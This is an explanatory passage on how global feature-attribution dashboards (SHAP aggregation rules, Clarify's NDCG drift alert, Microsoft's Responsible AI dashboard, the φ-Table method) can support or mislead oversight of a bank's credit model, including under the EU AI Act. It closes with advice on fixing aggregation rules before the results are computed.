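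If this works, merging explanations only requires combining their parts. A set of parts that is enough for prompt 1 and a set that is enough for prompt 2 are together enough for both, because the parts that only one prompt needs do no harm on the other. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore expect their local descriptions to combine into global ones. However, training can only approximate the property, and they have applied the method to a small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. The merged set also grows with every prompt that needs a new part, so an overseer who wants a short account of many behaviours still has to decide what to leave out.

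## What should a global dashboard used for oversight show?

A global dashboard's designers decide what it leaves out, and users who keep the default settings accept those decisions. Two commercial tools, Amazon SageMaker Clarify and Microsoft's Responsible AI dashboard, show how much the defaults matter.

### Amazon's default settings

Clarify, made by Amazon's cloud-computing business AWS, computes SHAP values with KernelSHAP. AWS's *Analysis Configuration Files* lists three ways to merge them: the mean of the absolute values (the default), the mean of the squared values, and the median.

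On the bank's table, the first two options both rank income first, postcode second and debt last. The mean squares are 33.7, 30.3 and 16.7 in squared points, which are hard to relate to a credit score. AWS describes the median option as the median of the local SHAP values, not of their absolute values. If half of the attributions in each of the bank's groups are positive and half are negative, the signed median is zero for all three features, whereas the medians of the absolute values are 6 for income, 4 for debt and 3 for postcode. A user who chose the median to limit the influence of outliers could therefore get scores that don't measure how much the model relies on each feature.

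Clarify's other defaults also affect the result. If the user supplies no reference data, Clarify divides the dataset into 1 to 12 clusters and computes one reference row from each. Next year's applicants may form different clusters, which would change the attributions even if the model stayed the same. For a classifier, Clarify explains the model's predictions as they are unless the user asks for log-odds, and this choice can reverse the ranking of two features.

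Clarify also leaves the local SHAP values out of its results unless the user asks for them. Without them, nobody can later apply a different aggregation rule or look at a small group. An overseer should therefore require the bank to save the whole attribution table.

AWS closed Clarify to new customers on 30 July 2026, but existing customers can keep using it. AWS's *Clarify availability change* recommends the SHAP package as a replacement, together with example monitoring code. Banks that follow this advice will have to choose and record more of the settings themselves.

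### An alert that can miss a complete reversal

Clarify can also warn users when a model's feature ranking on live data differs from its ranking on the training data. AWS's *Feature attribution drift for models in production* gives the formula, a measure called NDCG that comes from the evaluation of search engines:

$$\text{NDCG}=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{m} a(f'_i)/\log_2(i+1)}{\sum_{i=1}^{m} a(f_i)/\log_2(i+1)}$$

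Here $a(f)$ is feature $f$'s global score on the training data, $f_i$ is the feature ranked $i$-th on the training data, and $f'_i$ is the feature ranked $i$-th on live data. The NDCG is 1 if the ranking has not changed, and Clarify raises an alert if the NDCG falls below 0.90. In AWS's example, a college admissions model has training scores of 0.70 for test results, 0.50 for grades and 0.05 for class rank. On live data the order reverses, so the NDCG falls to 0.69 and Clarify raises an alert.

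The same reversal would not trigger an alert at the bank. Its scores are 5 for income, 4.33 for postcode and 4 for debt. If the live order were debt, postcode, income, the NDCG would be

$$\frac{4+4.33/1.585+5/2}{5+4.33/1.585+4/2}=0.95.$$

A complete reversal gives the lowest possible value, so no change in the order of these three features can set off the alert. The formula gives little weight to swaps between features with similar scores. This is a reasonable way to ignore noise, but it can also hide a serious change. Suppose the bank's model has a fourth feature, the applicant's age, with a training score of 0.1. If age rose to second place on live data, the NDCG would be 0.92, still above the threshold.

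The live scores affect the NDCG only through the order they produce. Postcode's score could double without triggering an alert, as long as its rank stayed the same. But retraining with a new random seed can easily trigger an alert. If the bank kept the training scores from run 1, where salary scored 7 and deposits 1, and then deployed the model from run 2, where these scores were swapped, the NDCG would be 0.72.

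An alert also doesn't identify the feature responsible. AWS's *Model Feature Attribution Drift Violations* explains that the check evaluates all the features together, so the log entry has no field for a feature. The sample message is confusing because it reports that a drift of 0.76 "exceeds threshold 0.9" when the problem is that 0.76 is below the threshold. However, Clarify publishes each feature's global score as a separate metric, according to AWS's *CloudWatch Metrics for Feature Drift Analysis*. A bank would do better to set an alarm on the score of a feature the model should not use than to rely on the combined alert.

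### Microsoft's dashboard

Microsoft's dashboard offers more ways to view the same attributions. *Use the Responsible AI dashboard in Azure Machine Learning studio* describes a bar plot of each feature's average importance, which the user can switch to a box plot of the importance values for all the data. Selecting a bar opens a plot of that feature's attributions against its values, which shows whether higher values raise or lower the output. Users can also define subgroups, called cohorts, and sort the features by their importance in any cohort.

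These options help a developer explore a model, but they also let a presenter choose what the reader sees. Sorting the bank's features by group C puts postcode first, and sorting them by group A puts it last. A slider sets how many features the plot lists, and if postcode falls just below the cutoff, a reader can't tell whether its score is moderate or zero.

Microsoft lists risk officers among the intended users of its dashboard and suggests attaching a PDF scorecard from it to compliance reports. The dashboard displays at most 5,000 data points, and Microsoft tells users with more data to reduce it to that size first. A random sample of 5,000 contains on average 50 members of a group that makes up 1% of applicants, which is enough for a rough estimate. But a group that makes up one in 10,000 applicants would be missing from about 60% of such samples. A bank that has to report on small groups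 should therefore draw a separate sample for each.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act treats AI systems for credit assessment as high-risk. Article 13 requires providers, who develop such systems, to make them "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret the system's output", where deployers are those who use the systems. Providers must also disclose the situations in which they can foresee a system endangering people's health, safety or basic rights. Under Article 14, people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limitations, interpret its output correctly, guard against relying on it too much, and override or stop it. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them, including the system's role and the main elements of the decision. None of these articles requires a feature ranking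 or mentions a rule for merging explanations.

Articles 13 and 14 do not yet apply to the bank. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the obligations for many high-risk systems, including credit assessment systems. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into products. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, the delay was partly meant to ensure that companies have the necessary standards and guidelines before the requirements begin. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act, so the bank should check its date separately.

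Caraker and colleagues interpret Article 13 as requiring much more. They argue that a provider who relies on a single model's SHAP ranking for transparency does not comply if features are correlated, and that any provider whose model has correlated features and who does not disclose the instability may be breaking the law. They say that this is their own interpretation, not legal advice, and that no regulator has reviewed it.

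Their conclusion is too broad, because correlated features can keep a stable order, as they did in the LendingClub data. The article also concerns circumstances that may lead to risks, and an unstable ranking creates a risk only if somebody relies on it. A more modest version of the argument is convincing. If a provider gives deployers a feature ranking to help them interpret the system, and knows that the ranking depends on the random seed, it should tell them.

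Caraker and colleagues also recommend that deployers average any attribution used in customer-facing decisions over at least 25 models. This fits poorly with Article 86, which concerns the decision a person received. If the deployed model refused an applicant mainly because of their salary, an average that gives salary and deposits equal importance does not explain the refusal. US lenders have the same problem with the notices they send to refused applicants under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

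### A rule for each question

The law doesn't prescribe an aggregation rule, so the overseer can choose one to suit each question. The table below lists suitable choices, derived from the theorems and experiments on these rules.

| Question | Suitable rule | Property it gives up | Warning to print |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model use a forbidden feature anywhere? | Largest absolute attribution, plus a direct test that changes the feature and reruns the model | The score doesn't reflect how many people the feature affects | A zero attribution does not prove that the model ignores the feature. This test does not cover proxies. |
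| What drives most decisions? | Median absolute attribution | Head office can't compute the score from branch scores | A feature can strongly affect almost half of applicants and still score zero. |
| What changed since last quarter? | Mean absolute rule, with both models run on the same reference applicants | The model effect and the population effect don't multiply to the total change | This shows changes in the model only. The reference applicants date from [quarter]. |
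| Does this hold for each group? | Mean absolute rule within each group, using only that group as the reference population | Group scores don't combine into the overall score | Features that define the groups score zero inside them. |

For a forbidden feature, the result of changing the feature directly matters more than its attribution. In the example where postcode decided loans but had SHAP values of zero, changing a middle-income applicant's postcode from expensive to cheap would have lowered the score from 55 to 45. This test may create unrealistic applicants, so a change in the output shows that the model responds to the field, but not that it treats any real applicant differently. The largest attribution still helps find the people the feature affects most, as long as someone checks that the value isn't an error.

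The median suits the second question because it describes a typical applicant. But if the bank wants to know what drives decisions, it should explain the decision instead of the score.

Tracking changes over time on a fixed set of applicants isolates the effect of retraining and prevents chain drift. Clarify's drift alert instead covers the case where the model stays the same and the applicants change.

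### A panel for the bank

A single panel can show both the overall scores and the differences between groups. The panel below uses the bank's three equal-sized groups. The large-effects column counts applicants whose score the feature moves by at least 5 points, the gap between the average score and the loan cutoff.

| Feature | Average effect, in points | Group A | Group B | Group C | Applicants with a large effect | Place |
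|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 5.0 | 6 | 1 | 8 | 67% | First |
| Postcode | 4.3 | 1 | 3 | 9 | 33% | Second or third |
| Debt | 4.0 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 33% | Second or third |

In the last column, each average has an assumed standard error of 0.2 points, so the order of postcode and debt is uncertain. A ranking by the averages alone would put postcode second without showing this uncertainty.

An auditor who is worried about redlining can see from this panel that postcode has little effect in group A and a very large one in group C. Sorting the features differently wouldn't hide this, because the panel shows every group. The bank should print a few notes underneath:

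- The effects ignore direction, and they do not add up to a meaningful total.
- For every feature, two thirds of applicants have some other feature with a larger effect.
- The scores describe the model now in use. Retraining could change their order.
- The reference population for every column is all applicants.

The last note is there because the panel's group columns don't follow the recommended rule for groups. They come from the original attribution table, so they average to the overall scores. To find out how the model treats people within group C, the bank would have to recompute their explanations with only group C as the reference population. It should show those results in a separate panel, since readers might otherwise try to average them.

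### Adding direction

*φ-Table* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to add direction and uncertainty to a global ranking. The method selects the features with the highest mean absolute SHAP values, then fits a linear regression to predict the model's output, rather than the true outcome, from them. The table lists each selected feature's SHAP score and rank next to its regression coefficient, standard error, confidence interval and p-value. The method standardises all the variables, so a coefficient of −0.4 for debt means that, with the other selected features equal, one standard deviation more debt goes with a model output 0.4 standard deviations lower.

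A feature can be important without having an overall direction. Suppose low, medium and high debt are equally common, evenly spaced and unrelated to the other features. The model adds 4 points for medium debt and subtracts 2 points for low or high debt. Debt then has a mean absolute SHAP value of 2.67, but its linear coefficient is zero because the score rises and then falls by the same amount. The panel should show a small plot of debt's attributions against its values, since an arrow pointing up or down would be wrong.

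The φ-table also reports a fidelity score, which is the share of the variance in the model's output that the regression reproduces. If it is 0.4, the regression misses 60% of the variance, and readers should put little trust in its coefficients. A second score measures stability. The method refits the regression on many random resamples of the inputs and records how far the coefficients move relative to their overall size. If $D$ is this relative distance, a resample scores $1/(1+D)$, and the stability score is the average over all resamples.

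Because the stability score covers all the coefficients together, it can stay high even when a small one changes. Suppose the coefficients are 1 for income and 0.05 for postcode. A resample that reverses postcode's direction, changing its coefficient to −0.05, still scores 0.91. The confidence interval for each coefficient is more useful for detecting such changes.

The φ-table may also leave out a feature that has a large effect on very few people, because the initial selection can miss it. The p-values don't account for that selection, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. The resampling changes only which inputs are used, so a narrow interval does not show that a retrained model would have the same coefficient.

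### Warning about retraining

Caraker and colleagues provide text that reports can use to disclose instability across retrained models. It includes the names of the correlated features, how often their order changes, and an instruction to treat them as interchangeable. For the bank, it would state that salary and deposits together score 8 points and that their order changed in half of the training runs.

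The word "interchangeable" is misleading if the report is about the deployed model, in which salary scored 7 and deposits 1. A better note would be: "This model relies much more on salary than on deposits. A retrained model could do the opposite."

The bank has to train several models to estimate how often the order changes. Caraker and colleagues also offer a check that needs only one tree ensemble. It counts how many trees use each of two correlated features and flags the pair if the counts are too close to distinguish statistically. On the breast-cancer data, 46 of the 49 flagged pairs were unstable, but the check found only 27% of all unstable pairs. On two datasets with many features, only 48% to 67% of the flagged pairs were unstable.

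Their recommended procedure nevertheless treats a single model's ranking as reliable if the check flags nothing. This is unsafe, because the check missed 73% of the unstable pairs on the breast-cancer data. A dashboard can add a warning when the check flags a problem, but the absence of flags doesn't justify omitting one.

### Do more panels help the reader?

Readers can misuse even a careful display. A 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues, cited by Okeson and colleagues, found that even experienced developers tended to misuse interpretability tools and trust them too much. Kaur and colleagues suggested that designers draw attention to the complications in a model's behaviour and counteract people's preference for simple explanations. Okeson and colleagues' interviews support this: seeing several rankings made developers less sure of their first answers, though the developers also worried about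 the time it took. Both studies were about developers, and risk officers usually have less experience with interpretability plots, so they may need the warnings more and have less use for extra rankings.

The concern about time is a good reason not to show every rule to every reader. Software can compare the rankings instead and report only the large disagreements. In the bank's table, postcode ranks first by the largest attribution and last by the median. The dashboard could note this in one line, with a link to the details. This would also help with models that have hundreds of features, too many to compare by hand.

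A more serious objection is that several panels let the presenter emphasize the most flattering one. A bank that wanted to play down its use of postcode could put the median at the top of its report and put the largest attribution in an appendix. Showing only one panel would not solve this, because the bank could still try several rules in private and publish only the one it liked.

### Fixing the rule before seeing the results

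The best protection is for the overseer to agree on the rules with the bank before anyone computes the attributions. Sarpong and Commey have a ten-item checklist that covers part of what they need to write down. It asks studies to state the assumptions behind their local attributions, such as what it means for a feature to be absent and what reference the explanation uses. For a global dashboard, the agreement should also cover how the bank will merge the attributions. A complete plan would specify:

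- the output to explain, such as the score, the probability of default or the decision
- the method of removing features, the reference population and the random seed
- the columns of the table, including which features to treat as one group
- the aggregation rule for each question, with any exponent or threshold
- the groups to report, and the smallest group size that the dashboard will show
- the number of training runs, and how the bank will choose the model to deploy

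Each of these settings can change a ranking. For example, splitting postcode into three identical columns could reduce its largest attribution from 9 points to 3 in each column. The bank would have a reason to do this if it knew the overseer would look at the largest attribution, so the plan has to fix the columns as well as the rule. It also has to limit the number of training runs, because a developer could otherwise retrain until a sensitive feature ranked lower.

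A fixed plan can also turn out to be wrong. After seeing the attributions, the bank might find that postcode matters most in a group nobody thought to list. It should be free to add a panel for that group, as long as it labels the panel as unplanned and still publishes the planned ones. Anything the overseer adds should carry the same label, since an overseer who tries enough rules can find one that makes the model look bad. If the bank has saved the full attribution table, each side can check whether the other's added panel holds under the agreed rules.
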